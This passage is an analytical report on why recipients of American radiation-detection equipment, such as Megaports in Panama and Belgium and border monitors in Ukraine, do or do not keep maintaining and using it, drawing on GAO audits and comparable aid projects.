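| Colón Container Terminal, Panama | January 2010 | January 2013 (planned) | 5% |
| Barcelona, Spain | June 2011 | July 2014 (planned) | 55% |

The last column covers the first scan, when a container passes a portal monitor. GAO found limited use of secondary scanning, the closer look after an alarm, at seven of the eight ports and in four of the five countries. The one exception must have been the only port GAO visited in its country, so all five ports in Belgium and Panama, where GAO visited more than one, had the problem. NNSA had already handed over four of those five ports but was still responsible for the Colón terminal.

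Officers therefore neglected secondary scanning both before and after handover. GAO does not show that use declined, because it gives no figures from the same port at different times.

### Two or three inspections for 200 alarms

GAO does not name the port where officers sent two or three containers a day for secondary scanning out of about 200 that set off alarms, but it says the port scanned about 73 per cent of its containers. Antwerp is the only Megaport with that figure. If the port was Antwerp, Belgian customs had been responsible for the equipment for about two years. Belgium is a rich country, and NNSA had spent more at Antwerp than at almost any other port, so a shortage of money would be an unlikely explanation for so few secondary scans.

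Officers in another country did slightly better, sending one of 17 containers for secondary scanning on the day before GAO's visit in January 2012. They told the auditors they kept the number low to avoid disrupting the port.

In both countries, officers let a container go if its shipping papers listed goods that could explain the alarm. NNSA had taught them to prioritize containers for a secondary scan based on the papers, the shipper, and the container's origin and destination. It encouraged as many secondary scans as possible but accepted that scanning every container that set off an alarm might not be practical. At American ports, officers have to rescan every container that sets off an alarm.

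An officer who dismisses 197 alarms may be right about every one. But a senior official at a global terminal operator pointed out that someone could hide material in a container after it left an honest exporter, and the papers would still look legitimate.

NNSA objected that Thailand used its more discriminating portal on every container that set off an alarm. GAO had not verified this claim. If it is true, a busy port with the right equipment can scan far more than one or two per cent of such containers.

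### A week without an answer

The worst case was in a Caribbean country that GAO does not name. American customs officers worked there under the Container Security Initiative, a Department of Homeland Security programme that identifies high-risk containers bound for the United States. From their room next to the Megaports operators, they occasionally heard alarms sound for several hours, and sometimes for up to a week, with no response from local customs.

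Eventually the noise annoyed the Americans enough that they called the local customs office. They did not know whether anyone ever inspected the containers. An alarm that goes unanswered for a week is little better than no alarm, because a ship could carry a container across an ocean in that time.

The country was probably the Dominican Republic or Jamaica. NNSA handed over the Dominican port in September 2011 and the first Jamaican terminal in June 2012, so the unanswered alarms could date from before or after a handover. The Americans blamed a shortage of customs staff. NNSA said the country had since hired a new lead officer and more employees, who were due for training in September 2012.

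Officials in all five countries had trouble recruiting, keeping or paying people to run the monitors and respond to alarms. The Dominican Republic and Panama were the only ones listed as worrying about paying for operations and maintenance, but even Belgium and Spain reported staffing problems.

The American agencies were not using the equipment well either. When American officers' own detectors broke at ports in two Caribbean countries, the officers sometimes inspected containers with the small devices they wore on their belts for personal safety, which are unsuitable for this purpose. NNSA had supplied the same ports with working portal monitors and handheld detectors, and a former manager of the programme said the officers only had to ask to use them.

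### Why Panama scanned so few containers

NNSA had spent about $16.5 million on four Megaports in Panama. Its programme plan estimated that the ports scanned between 5 and 20 per cent of their containers, but Panamanian customs officials told GAO that they scanned less than 1 per cent.

NNSA said this was partly a result of the design. As a first step, it had agreed to put the monitors next to the Container Security Initiative's imaging machines, to scan every container the Americans had selected, which was a small fraction of the traffic. If NNSA is right, most containers in Panama had never passed the monitors, which is different from a country losing interest once the donor stops paying.

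Expanding beyond this first step was difficult. About 85 per cent of containers passing through the Panama Canal are transshipped, meaning they come off one ship and leave on another. They may never go through a gate where NNSA could install a fixed monitor. Officers also have less time and information to judge an alarm, because these containers leave the port quickly and often come with little shipping data.

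NNSA had developed a mobile portal that staff can drive to the containers, and it planned to send one to a Panamanian port. In March 2012 the company running the terminal told GAO that it had not agreed to the plan and was worried about delays. Operators at two of the four ports said they were unwilling to scan any more containers because they saw no economic benefit.

### What customs services and terminal operators stood to gain

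A terminal operator makes money by moving containers quickly. It bears some of the cost of a slow inspection but gets almost none of the benefit of catching nuclear material on its way to another country. It would have more reason to scan if customers paid more for scanned cargo or a government required scanning, but neither seems to have been true in Panama. GAO's *Preventing Nuclear Smuggling*, a 2005 audit, had already found that governments were reluctant to join the program because they feared scanning would delay trade.

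Customs services have more reason to care about scanning. Panamanian customs officials supported the programme and told GAO that a nuclear or radiological incident at the canal would take years to clean up and cause economic chaos around the world. But they needed private companies to cooperate in order to scan more containers. Customs officers also have to deal with the delays their inspections cause, which gives them a reason to accept shipping papers that explain an alarm.

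The official at the global terminal operator doubted that countries would keep the monitors running if the American programme ended, because they would no longer have a diplomatic or economic reason to do so. His company had already begun looking into the cost of removing them. The company disliked scanning, so it had some interest in making this prediction, but it was also prepared to spend time planning for it.

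### When the port country shared the cost

NNSA hoped that countries would feel more responsible for monitors they had helped to pay for. Eight countries had contributed an estimated $44 million at 15 ports, where NNSA had spent $168 million. The host country usually paid for design, construction and installation, and NNSA supplied the equipment, training and technical support.

Mexico paid the most, about $19 million, and outspent NNSA at two of its four ports. Belgium paid about $17 million and Spain about $5 million, while Panama paid only $72,600 through formal arrangements. These figures are unaudited and leave out informal help. For example, the terminal operator at Caucedo provided fibre-optic cables, and one in the Philippines supplied power and other infrastructure.

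Panama's small contribution fits NNSA's theory, but Belgium's doesn't. Belgium had paid for a sixth of the work at Antwerp, yet secondary scanning there was limited. A single payment towards construction shows that a government wants the monitors, but it doesn't pay for officers to inspect containers every day for years afterwards.

GAO and NNSA also disagreed about China, which had contributed $256,000 and agreed to equip one port, Shanghai, although NNSA ranked 12 Chinese ports in its top 100. China scanned only exports, did not share its scanning data and insisted on Chinese-made monitors, which NNSA had to test first. GAO saw all this as a lack of commitment. NNSA replied that locally made equipment can be easier for a country to sustain.

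NNSA has a good argument about the monitors, since a local manufacturer can presumably supply parts and technicians more easily. GAO is more convincing about the data, because without monthly data from Shanghai, NNSA could not routinely tell whether the monitors there were in use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory analyses such data from most Megaports to see whether the monitors work, how often their alarms sound and how many containers they scan.

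### What the ports caught, and what Rotterdam bought

According to NNSA, 13 countries reported about 155 interdictions of radiological material at Megaports. Belgian customs stopped 15 contaminated containers from Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Spanish officers found improperly discarded medical isotopes, and Jamaican officers found contaminated scrap metal.

These finds protect public health and show that officers acted on some alarms, but GAO does not mention any weapons-usable material among them. The finds are also few compared with the alarms, since 200 a day at a single port is 73,000 a year. Most alarms have harmless causes, so a low share of interdictions is normal, but without more secondary scanning nobody can say how many dangerous containers got through.

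A few countries added to the equipment NNSA had given them. After Fukushima, Spanish customs bought handheld detectors for airports and scanning equipment for six other seaports. NNSA reported that 19 countries had added equipment or expressed an interest in doing so, but those that only expressed an interest may never have bought any.

Rotterdam is the clearest case of a host country investing after the handover. NNSA had spent only about $4.3 million there, less than a tenth of what it spent at Antwerp, and it handed over the equipment in October 2007. The Dutch government replaced the four American monitors with more than 40 because it wanted to scan all the port's imports and exports. Four monitors could not have done this at Europe's largest seaport, so the American equipment worked more like a trial. The Dutch wanted universal scanning and could afford it, and a handover agreement can't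 guarantee either condition. GAO doesn't report how Rotterdam's officers respond to alarms, so the Dutch investment doesn't necessarily show that the equipment is used carefully.

### Equipment that never reached a port

NNSA also had trouble finding places for some of its equipment. It owned 44 spectroscopic portal monitors, which can identify a radioactive substance as well as detect it, and used them for secondary scanning. It bought 12 in 2006 for about $600,000 each. The Department of Homeland Security gave it the other 32 in 2010 and 2011, after cancelling its own programme because the monitors performed badly in rigorous tests. NNSA officials told GAO that they had changed the monitors' name to avoid association with that programme, but NNSA denied this in its written response.

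By February 2012 NNSA had sent 16 of the 44 monitors to foreign seaports and American laboratories, and the other 28 were in storage. Storing these monitors and other unused detectors cost about $1.3 million a year in 2010 and 2011.

In 2008 NNSA also bought four straddle carriers, large vehicles that can drive over rows of stacked containers and scan them. They cost about $18 million in total, and two of them stood idle. NNSA had meant one for Taiwan, but the port changed its layout and could no longer use it. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to take the other for an American port but decided against it, partly because of its operating cost. NNSA next considered an Italian port, but that port lost a major shipping customer and decided to stop using straddle carriers.

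This case shows the risk of buying specialised equipment for one port. An ordinary portal monitor can go to another gate or another country, but few ports can use a $4.5 million scanning vehicle. No recipient ever had these machines, so the case is not evidence of how recipients look after equipment.

### The proposed 85 per cent cut

In early 2012 the administration proposed cutting the Megaports budget from $132.7 million to $19.6 million for fiscal year 2013. The remaining money was meant to sustain existing ports. Completing all 100 ports by 2018 would have cost another $1.26 billion, according to NNSA.

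The White House's Office of Management and Budget gave several reasons for the cut:

- NNSA had already equipped many of the most important ports, so each new one would add less.
- Smugglers could shield or mask nuclear material, or avoid the equipped ports.
- NNSA measured success by counting equipped ports and those where the host country had shared the cost, which did not show whether the programme worked.
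- NNSA had difficulty finding out how countries used the monitors after handover.
- The government had 21 nonproliferation programmes, and the office preferred those that secured or removed nuclear material directly.

GAO's visits support the complaint about measurement. NNSA counted all four of Panama's ports as successes, although customs officials there said they scanned less than 1 per cent of the traffic. It also counted Southampton as operational more than two years after ending its operations there. GAO thought the lack of useful measures might have contributed to the proposed cut.

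But low use is a stronger argument against adding ports than against supporting the existing ones. The Senate Appropriations Committee feared that $19.6 million would be too little to sustain the installed systems, keep experienced staff and meet commitments to other countries. The budget office accepted that the monitors had some value in keeping contaminated scrap metal out of circulation, deterring smugglers and helping the United States build relationships with the port countries.

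NNSA suspended negotiations with 17 countries and cancelled planned deployments in five others. Agreements with two of the countries had been imminent, and the programme's former manager thought that backing out would damage the agency's credibility. To keep its promises to ports that already had monitors, NNSA decided to fund up to three years of maintenance before handover in some countries, instead of its usual one year at a time. Those countries then depended less on the next budget, but they would still have to pay for everything themselves once the contracts ended.

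The final cut was probably smaller than the proposed one. A temporary law kept agencies at about their 2012 funding until March 2013, and the president signed a law covering the rest of the year on 26 March (Behrens 2014, *Energy and Water Development*). The administration had proposed $92.6 million for 2013 for the Second Line of Defense, which included the Megaports. GAO later reported that the programme spent $167.9 million that year, down from $241.7 million in 2012. Some of the 2013 spending may have been money left over from earlier years, and GAO does not separate the seaports from the land borders.

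### What NNSA changed after the audit

In the audit, GAO criticised NNSA for having no long-term plan for the ports after handover and for not systematically checking whether countries still used the equipment. NNSA had given GAO a draft plan after a meeting in July 2012 and finished it in October, the month the audit came out. The draft included measures of how well each country was keeping up its operations, and limited help such as technical advice. This only partly solved the problem. In 2016, GAO found that a newer programme plan still lacked goals for the period after handover.

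NNSA also adopted a new measure of success, the number of sites that recipients are sustaining. GAO had suggested measuring interdictions, the share of the world's container traffic scanned, or how long countries keep operating the equipment, and it lists the new measure as NNSA's response. The new measure is better than counting installations, but it would not have shown how few containers Panama scanned.

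GAO had told NNSA to stop spending Megaports money on testing spectroscopic monitors and to clear out the equipment in storage. NNSA stopped the tests and disposed of all its spectroscopic monitors. It found nowhere to use the two idle straddle carriers, which had cost about $9 million, so it took them apart for spares for the carriers already in use.

In December 2012, the American agencies also agreed on written procedures for working together at the ports and promised to hold quarterly calls. These steps should have made American officers less likely to listen to an alarm for days before telling anyone, but they did not give the local customs service more staff.

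### The ports since 2012

The handovers after 2012 went better than the terminal operator had predicted, though many were late. By the end of fiscal year 2015 (American fiscal years end in September), recipients were paying for 35 of the 45 ports. The table below compares the dates in the 2012 audit with the country-level dates GAO gave in 2016.

| Port | Handover date in the 2012 audit | Country's handover date in the 2016 audit |
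|---|---|---|
| Cartagena, Colombia | April 2012 | Fiscal year 2014 |
| Puerto Cortés, Honduras | September 2012 | Fiscal year 2015 |
| Last two ports in Panama | January 2013 | Fiscal year 2014 |
| Colombo, Sri Lanka | April 2013 | Fiscal year 2014 |
| Mombasa, Kenya | February 2014 | Expected in 2016 |
| Djibouti | March 2014 | Expected in 2018 |
| Busan, South Korea | March 2014 | No date |
| Chittagong, Bangladesh | July 2014 | Expected in 2017 |
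| Barcelona, Spain | July 2014 | Fiscal year 2014 |
| Second terminal at Kingston, Jamaica | March 2015 | Fiscal year 2015 |
| Buenos Aires, Argentina | September 2015 | Fiscal year 2014 |
| Qasim, Pakistan | No date | Expected in 2018 |

The right-hand column gives the date when a country's last site switched to local funding, so some of its ports may have switched earlier. Countries still in transition had 19 of the 45 Megaports. At least nine of those 19 must already have been locally funded, because the total was 35 and only 26 Megaports were in other countries.

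In 2012 NNSA expected Bangladesh, Djibouti and Kenya to need help beyond the usual three years, and all three were still in transition in 2016. Honduras received its first extension because of political turmoil. Sri Lanka and Colombia asked for extensions and completed their handovers in fiscal year 2014, so extra time did not always mean indefinite dependence on American support.

Two other ports lost their monitors even though neither recipient had let them decay, so a single count can mislead. At Southampton, NNSA ended operations in June 2010, when a related American scanning programme there closed. It gave a spectroscopic monitor to the UK Border Agency, which moved it to another port. At Haifa in Israel, NNSA dismantled a trial installation in January 2012 because it planned to build a permanent one.

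Panama completed its handover in fiscal year 2014. It had presumably met NNSA's 15 conditions by then, but none of them requires a port to scan a particular share of its containers. GAO's auditors did not return to any of the eight ports for the 2016 audit, so they did not check whether Panama was scanning more containers or whether customs officers in the Caribbean were responding to alarms.

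## How has the war in Ukraine affected the handover there?

Ukraine has had to maintain its American-funded equipment during a war, and fighting destroyed some of its radiation monitors after 2014. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, NNSA has paid to salvage old monitors and install new ones, though its own staff could not inspect the new ones in person. NNSA hopes to hand over the border monitors in 2028, but some of its other work depends on the fighting ending.

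### What Ukraine had before 2022

By 2022 NNSA had installed detection systems at about 90 official entry points and supplied 18 mobile systems, according to GAO's *Ukraine* (2025). NNSA had also improved security at 83 buildings with radioactive materials, moved disused radioactive sources from 11 sites into secure storage, and replaced sources with other technology at three sites. A hospital that replaces a caesium device with an X-ray machine, for example, no longer has a radioactive source to protect from theft.

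NNSA spent about $116 million on this work in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, two-thirds of it on smuggling detection. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Work in Ukraine | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling detection | 16.3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 21.6 |
| Security of radioactive sources | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Security of nuclear material and plants | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

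American spending on smuggling detection in Ukraine stayed at around $10 million a year from 2018 to 2021. It might have fallen if Ukraine had been steadily taking over the upkeep of its monitors. But the figures include new equipment, some of it bought in earlier years, so they don't show how much NNSA was still paying for maintenance. Fiscal year 2022 includes the first seven months of the full-scale war.

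NNSA has always required its partners to operate the monitors themselves, according to the Department of Energy, so Ukrainian officers were responsible for the alarms from the beginning. Under the usual arrangement, Ukraine would also take over maintenance three to five years after each monitor was switched on. GAO does not say how many of the 90 entry points had reached that stage by 2022.

There is no public count of the monitors lost after 2014. GAO's 2016 audit says only that fighting had destroyed some. By then Russia had seized Crimea and parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and the State Department had provided $630,000 to help Ukrainian agencies find abandoned nuclear and radioactive material near the fighting. Losses from the fighting aren't evidence that Ukraine neglected its equipment, and the condition of monitors in Russian-occupied territory is unknown.

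### What the extra $161.3 million paid for

Congress gave NNSA $35 million in September 2022 and another $126.3 million that December to respond to the war. Most of this money did not go to the programmes that had been equipping Ukraine's borders and storage sites. GAO gives the following breakdown:

- $110.3 million went to NNSA's counterterrorism office, which had run no routine programmes in Ukraine. It trained teams to respond to nuclear incidents, set up remote sensing of radiation releases, and bought high-performance computing for American laboratories.
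- $49.0 million went to Global Material Security, the part of NNSA responsible for the border monitors and for protecting nuclear and radioactive material.
- $2.0 million supported the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-affiliated nuclear agency, in Ukraine.

The full $161.3 million is therefore a poor measure of what Ukraine will have to maintain, because some of what it bought, such as the computers, is in the United States. The $49.0 million is a better measure, and is about three times what Global Material Security spent in Ukraine in fiscal year 2021.

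Part of that money helped Ukraine's border guards keep portal monitors running and salvage others. GAO doesn't say how many monitors the war damaged, or whether the guards salvaged monitors by moving them whole or by reusing their parts. NNSA also installed monitors at new border crossings, which will add to Ukraine's maintenance costs.

Explosions in the war can damage buildings where radioactive sources are stored, or cut the data links that would warn someone about the damage. NNSA paid to monitor these buildings and work around broken links. It also bought vehicles and equipment to remove disused sources and protect those that had to stay.

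Other donors sent equipment too. Between February 2022 and December 2023, the State Department committed $54.0 million and the Department of Defense $44.9 million, partly for radiation detectors and partly for protection against other threats. The IAEA arranged 84 deliveries, worth more than $14.5 million, to 23 Ukrainian agencies. NNSA set up a task force to coordinate the American work, and the agencies hold weekly calls, an improvement on the unshared equipment lists that GAO found in 2006. Even so, someone will eventually have to keep track of detectors belonging to the border guards, the police, the National Guard, the emergency services and other agencies.

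### Checking equipment from a distance

Because NNSA staff could not inspect deliveries in person, the agency and its contractors asked for photographs or videos showing that equipment had arrived and was working. Argonne National Laboratory requested photographs and certificates of assembly for emergency generators at nuclear power plants. Some of the photographs GAO examined showed serial numbers. NNSA also required one supplier of radiation monitoring equipment to provide proof of every purchase, not just the expensive ones.

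A serial number makes it harder to pass off one detector as two. A video can show a monitor sounding an alarm when someone brings a test source near it. But neither shows whether the monitor will still work the following winter or whether officers inspect the trucks that set it off. NNSA can detect some later faults from a monitor's daily data files, as long as the site can still send them.

GAO reported no fraud in the Ukrainian work, but it criticised NNSA for not assessing the risk of fraud across the whole effort, given the war, the rush to spend the money and Ukraine's history of corruption. NNSA had less than three months to commit the first $35 million. Its officials replied that the Department of Energy's guidance did not say when to reassess the risk, and that the contractors were ultimately responsible for managing it. The department promised to change the guidance by 31 March 2026,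 according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE, NNSA could do better in monitoring fraud on Ukraine funds* (2025), but GAO still lists this recommendation as open.

### What NNSA intends to hand over

NNSA had handed over some of the newer work by early 2025. Ukraine had 19 teams equipped and trained to collect forensic evidence after a nuclear incident, and it had taken over training local authorities to protect civilians. It had also begun managing data from radiation sensors. This work was relatively easy to transfer because it consisted largely of skills and teaching materials. But the 30 user licences NNSA supplied with the sensor system last three years, so someone will soon have to pay to renew them.

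The war has made the equipment harder to hand over. In June 2025 GAO reported that NNSA intended to transfer three more lines of work but had not documented its plans.

| Work to be handed over | When | How NNSA judges readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Installing portal monitors at border crossings, and training | 2028 | Five yes-or-no questions, asked every quarter |
| Protecting sites with radioactive material, and secure transport | When the conflict ends or security stabilises | 47 yes-or-no questions about the country and 38 about each site |
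| Installing and maintaining sensors that detect radiation releases remotely | When the conflict ends or security stabilises | No measure published |

For the border monitors, NNSA asks these questions about each Ukrainian agency:

- Does it have a written document that sets out its role and responsibilities?
- Does it consistently follow that document?
- Has it trained the relevant staff?
- Is its equipment maintained, working and capable of doing the job?
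- Does someone routinely evaluate how effective the whole system is?

None of the five covers who is paying, so an agency could get a "yes" for maintenance even if an American contractor was doing all the repairs.

The questions about radioactive sources are better in this respect. NNSA asks whether a site's managers understand what its security equipment costs, and whether the site has started paying for things NNSA used to cover. It also asks whether Ukraine's inspectors can make unannounced visits and enforce the rules.

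War makes the answers harder to interpret. A crossing might fail the maintenance question because its technicians are careless, because they have joined the army, or because a missile hit the power supply. Better training would help only in the first case, so NNSA would need to record the reason for each "no". The agency's assessments of its Ukrainian partners are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how close Ukraine was to meeting either set of conditions.

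### Could NNSA have planned during the war?

NNSA officials said it was difficult to plan the transfer of some emergency preparedness work because they did not know how long the war would last, what nuclear threats would remain afterwards, or whether Ukraine would be able to pay. Ukraine was also under martial law, so NNSA was working with different agencies from those that would do the work in peacetime.

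GAO answered that NNSA could write a plan and revise it as conditions changed. A plan would show Ukrainian agencies what they still had to do and record the conditions NNSA thought necessary for a handover.

NNSA makes a good point about martial law. If it trained a wartime agency to maintain the sensors and another agency took them over after the war, much of the training could be wasted. A firm transfer date would also have been unrealistic.

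GAO's recommendation explicitly accepted that the timing of the handover might be uncertain. NNSA had already tied two of the three lines of work to conditions instead of dates, and it could have written down what each side needed to do in the meantime. A plan could also name both the wartime agency and its likely successor. Without a plan, a Ukrainian official would find it hard to ask the finance ministry for a maintenance budget, because nobody could say what the agency would have to maintain.

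Later events also support GAO's position. In September 2025, while the war continued, NNSA completed formal transition plans for both programmes. The plans set out timelines and costs for each project, the responsibilities of the Ukrainian partners, and ways to check whether they are meeting their obligations. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented.

The plans exist, but that doesn't mean Ukraine has taken over the equipment. It's unclear from GAO's summary whether the Ukrainian agencies have formally accepted the responsibilities the plans assign them. As in Russia, an American plan can't oblige them to pay.

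### Can Ukraine afford the upkeep?

NNSA officials doubted whether Ukraine could find the resources to sustain some of the work, but GAO gives no Ukrainian budget figures. Before the war, NNSA spent about $10 million a year on smuggling detection there, including new equipment, so replacing the American money for upkeep alone would presumably have cost Ukraine less. The cost may be higher now because the country has more equipment and some of it has been through a war.

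An amount of this size is small for a national government, but Ukraine also has to pay for air defence and repairs to its power stations. A finance ministry could reasonably give radiation monitors a low priority, so Ukraine might not fund their upkeep even if it could afford to.

### How much American money is left?

The administration has twice proposed cutting the programmes that supported this work. The table gives their worldwide budgets in millions of dollars, from the 2026 request and the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* justification for fiscal year 2027. Neither document gives a separate figure for Ukraine, and much of the radiological security money goes to work inside the United States.

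| Programme | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence | 181.3 | 140.6 | 181.3 | 136.5 |
| Radiological Security | 246.0 | 186.4 | 258.0 | 193.1 |
| International Nuclear Security | 64.7 | 62.9 | 86.0 | 61.0 |

For 2026, the administration wanted to cut counter-smuggling aid by 22 per cent, partly by reducing maintenance support abroad, but Congress kept it at $181.3 million, the same as in 2024 and 2025. For 2027, the administration has asked for 25 per cent less than Congress provided in 2026. NNSA says it can manage with less new money because the larger 2026 budget will pay for projects it will carry out in 2027.

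The proposed cut looks permanent, which this explanation alone does not account for, since it would lead one to expect the budget to recover in 2028. The Department of Energy projects $139.2 million for 2028 and only $147.7 million by 2031, still almost a fifth below the 2026 level. NNSA also says it is speeding up the full handover of systems, training and maintenance to partners.

That policy fits badly with Ukraine, where NNSA has said it cannot hand over some of the work until the conflict ends or the security situation stabilises. The 2027 justification says the counter-smuggling programme will strengthen its partners' defences in the Indo-Pacific, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, but doesn't list Europe. The omission suggests that Ukraine will have to compete for a smaller budget with countries the administration considers more important, though it doesn't prove that the Ukrainian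 work has ended.

Congress may reject the cut again. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 25 for a bill that would give NNSA $27 billion in total for 2027, according to ExchangeMonitor's *House Appropriations passes energy and water bill* (2026). Congress does not appear to have enacted a figure yet for counter-smuggling aid in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

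## Why do some recipients keep paying and others stop?

No single explanation fits all the cases. A lack of money helps explain why equipment stays broken, but is much less useful for explaining why officers ignore equipment that works. That seems to depend more on who bears the burden of using the equipment and who benefits. Recipients may also see little threat, face no penalty for neglect, or have received equipment they would not have chosen.

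| Possible explanation | What one would expect to find if it were right |
|---|---|
| Lack of money | Poor recipients leave equipment broken, and rich ones maintain and use it |
| Low perceived threat | Countries that fear nuclear smuggling look after their equipment, whatever their income |
| Costs fall on people who gain nothing | Working equipment goes unused where it slows people down |
| Weak regulation | Upkeep is better where an inspector can impose a real penalty |
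| The donor chose the equipment | Recipients maintain what they asked for and neglect the rest |

Donors have faced the same problem with other kinds of equipment, and two American audits are particularly useful for comparison.

### Scanners at the Afghan border

Starting in 2006, the American military bought drive-through scanners for five Afghan customs posts to help catch drug smugglers and collect more customs duty. The scanners cost $12.1 million, and operation, training and maintenance brought the total to as much as $62.6 million, according to WGBH's *Millions in U.S. Funds Spent on Border Equipment in Afghanistan* (2017).

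American advisers and contractors provided training and maintenance for the scanning equipment at five Afghan posts until 2014. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an auditor created by Congress, inspected the posts in March and April 2017. *US Wasted Millions on Gear to Curb Drug Trafficking in Afghanistan* (2017) reports that only Kabul airport had any working scanners that officers were using as intended. The equipment at the other four posts, worth $9.48 million, was out of order, and officials at three of them said it had not worked for at least two years.

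SIGAR's review, published that November, found that the equipment outside Kabul had stopped working almost as soon as the advisers left, and concluded that the Afghan government had been "unable or unwilling" to sustain the investment, according to the journalist Copp. US Central Command, which had paid for the scanners, replied that the programme had worked until American policy required a withdrawal, but agreed that the Afghan government lacked the will or the capacity to continue.

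A donor would need to know which of the two was missing. The running costs average about $6 million a year over eight years. Afghan customs revenue was between $698 million and $1.1 billion a year in the early 2010s, according to Defense One's *Border Corruption Is Costing the Afghan Government Millions* (2014), so running the scanners would have used less than 1 per cent of it. The government had many other uses for this money, but such a small share makes it harder to believe that the government could not pay.

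Corruption may also explain why some recipients stop paying. In 2014 SIGAR expected systemic corruption to hold back customs revenue. The Afghan treasury stood to gain from working scanners, but an officer who took bribes to let trucks through would have been better off with a broken one. Officers may have neglected the scanners for this reason, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### A road in Georgia and a port in Benin

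The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American government aid agency, paid to rebuild 217 kilometres of road between Georgia's capital, Tbilisi, and the isolated Samtskhe-Javakheti region, cutting the drive from eight and a quarter hours to two and three-quarters. According to GAO's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2012), MCC required Georgia to spend a set amount on maintaining its national roads while the aid agreement was in force. MCC reported that this spending rose from $33.6 million in 2006 to $56 million in 2010.

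The requirement ended with the agreement. A Georgian official gave GAO higher figures for the road maintenance budget, but they fell from $90 million in 2010 to $81 million in 2011 and $63 million in 2012. The government set aside about $720,000 of the 2012 budget for the American-funded road. Clearing snow from just part of that road had cost almost $700,000 in the winter of 2010–11.

When GAO's auditors visited in December 2011, a snowdrift about a quarter of a kilometre long had closed one section. MCC's engineer reported that the section was still closed in March. The auditors also saw broken guardrails and drains filling with eroded soil. Georgian officials said they had contracts for snow clearance and repairs, and the engineer did find crews doing some routine work.

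MCC officials told GAO that the Georgian government preferred building new roads to maintaining old ones, but they hoped it would maintain this road as a source of national pride. A shortage of maintenance money is hard to separate from that preference, because a government that favours new roads will have less left for old ones. Poor construction added to the problem. The builders handed over the road with about 700 listed defects, and one 15-kilometre section had to be completely repaved.

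The same audit covered a port in Cotonou, Benin, where MCC spent about $188 million. Two months after the aid agreement ended, the port's security system and fire station lacked staff, and trucks spent an average of 28 hours in the port, up from 24 before the project. The new wharf was not in use, partly because the port authority could not afford to deepen the approach for large ships. It had planned to pay for the dredging with a fee from the wharf's private operator but had underestimated the cost. The port authority stood to earn money from the wharf, so a lack of benefit cannot explain the delay. MCC objected that it had never expected all the landward work to be finished by then.

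### When money is the problem

Money is a constraint in some countries. National laboratory officials told GAO in 2016 that some partners might never be able to take full responsibility for their radiation monitors, usually for economic reasons. Several partners also lacked trained staff.

Wealth does not fully explain how well recipients maintain and use their monitors. Belgian customs officers rarely followed up alarms, and American customs let some tests lapse even though it had money for maintenance. Honduras, which is much poorer than Belgium, took over the cost of its monitors by 2015, though it needed extra time.

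Georgia took over its radiation monitors in fiscal year 2012, when it was struggling to maintain the road, so national income alone does not explain the difference. The monitors may have been cheaper to maintain, or the government may have cared more about them because Georgian police had caught people selling highly enriched uranium.

### Whose threat is it?

The best evidence that a low perceived threat matters comes from Russia. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) reported, in its chapter "The Need for Russian Champions of MPC&A", that few Russian officials denied the importance of securing nuclear material. But many were not convinced that they had to replace the Soviet system of gates and guards, especially at Russia's expense. Russian specialists and officials told the report's committee of American experts that Russia would have had little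 interest in joining the programme without the economic crisis and the American money.

The committee also pointed out that it is hard to persuade Russians to spend scarce money on protecting the United States. It recommended arguing that a nuclear explosion anywhere would harm every country.

Discussing border monitors, NNSA officials told GAO that officials in countries far from large stocks of nuclear material may not understand the danger as well. Finding radioactive material can change this. After officers in one country used American mobile detectors to find radioactive caesium and radium, a foreign minister decided to send such detectors to all official crossings on the northern border.

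Being close to danger doesn't always keep a recipient paying, though. When a war broke out near two partner countries, their governments concentrated on military security and gave less attention to nuclear smuggling, and the arrival of refugees made this worse. To keep paying, a recipient has to see nuclear smuggling as more urgent than its other problems, which is hard for a country next to a war.

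Fear of an attack isn't enough to keep recipients paying either. Panamanian customs officials took the threat to the canal seriously, but their ports scanned very few containers.

### Who pays and who benefits

*Incentives for Nuclear Security*, a paper by the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn, explains why people neglect equipment they could afford to use. Managers who spend money on protection have less for production, and employees who spend time on security procedures have less for work that might lead to promotion.

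This fits Panama's terminal operators, who saw no economic benefit in scanning, and the Russian employees who left a gate open because the locks were a nuisance. Measures against insiders interrupt everyone's work, so it also fits the experts' belief that Russian sites neglect those measures.

Of the five explanations, this one accounts best for equipment that works but goes unused. It is weaker as a prediction, because almost any security equipment inconveniences somebody, so after a failure one can nearly always find a person who had no reason to use it. To test it properly, someone would have to identify who gains and who loses from the equipment at each site before handover, and then see which sites kept using it.

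### Rules and penalties

In an essay on securing nuclear stockpiles, Bunn argues that most nuclear managers will not invest in expensive security unless effectively enforced rules require it. The experts GAO interviewed about insider theft in Russia made much the same argument.

There is some indirect evidence that Russian law may have influenced which projects facility managers wanted. According to the National Research Council, the leaders of every Russian facility its committee visited complained that the Department of Energy was reluctant to fund important projects. Department officials said that these projects did not match its priorities, even if Russian law required them. Much of the disagreement was about perimeter security. However, the managers were asking for American money, and they might not have wanted the same projects if their own facilities had to pay.

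American ports have a stricter rescanning rule than NNSA's partners do, but some skipped a required test of the monitors. This suggests that rules need someone to check that they are followed.

### When the donor picks the equipment

The Department of Energy preferred to spend money close to the nuclear material, while Russian managers often wanted better fences around the whole site. The committee thought the department too often insisted on its own priorities. The department also signed some contracts directly with equipment suppliers, so Russian sites had less control over what the suppliers installed. When problems followed, managers sometimes resisted the new equipment.

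The contracts were often very small. By May 2005 the department had negotiated more than 420 tasks with one institute in Obninsk, worth $15.3 million in total, or about $36,000 each. Managers at one Russian institute said a task worth less than $100,000 had required 11 visits by American specialists. A site that leaves contract management to the Americans gets little practice managing its own suppliers.

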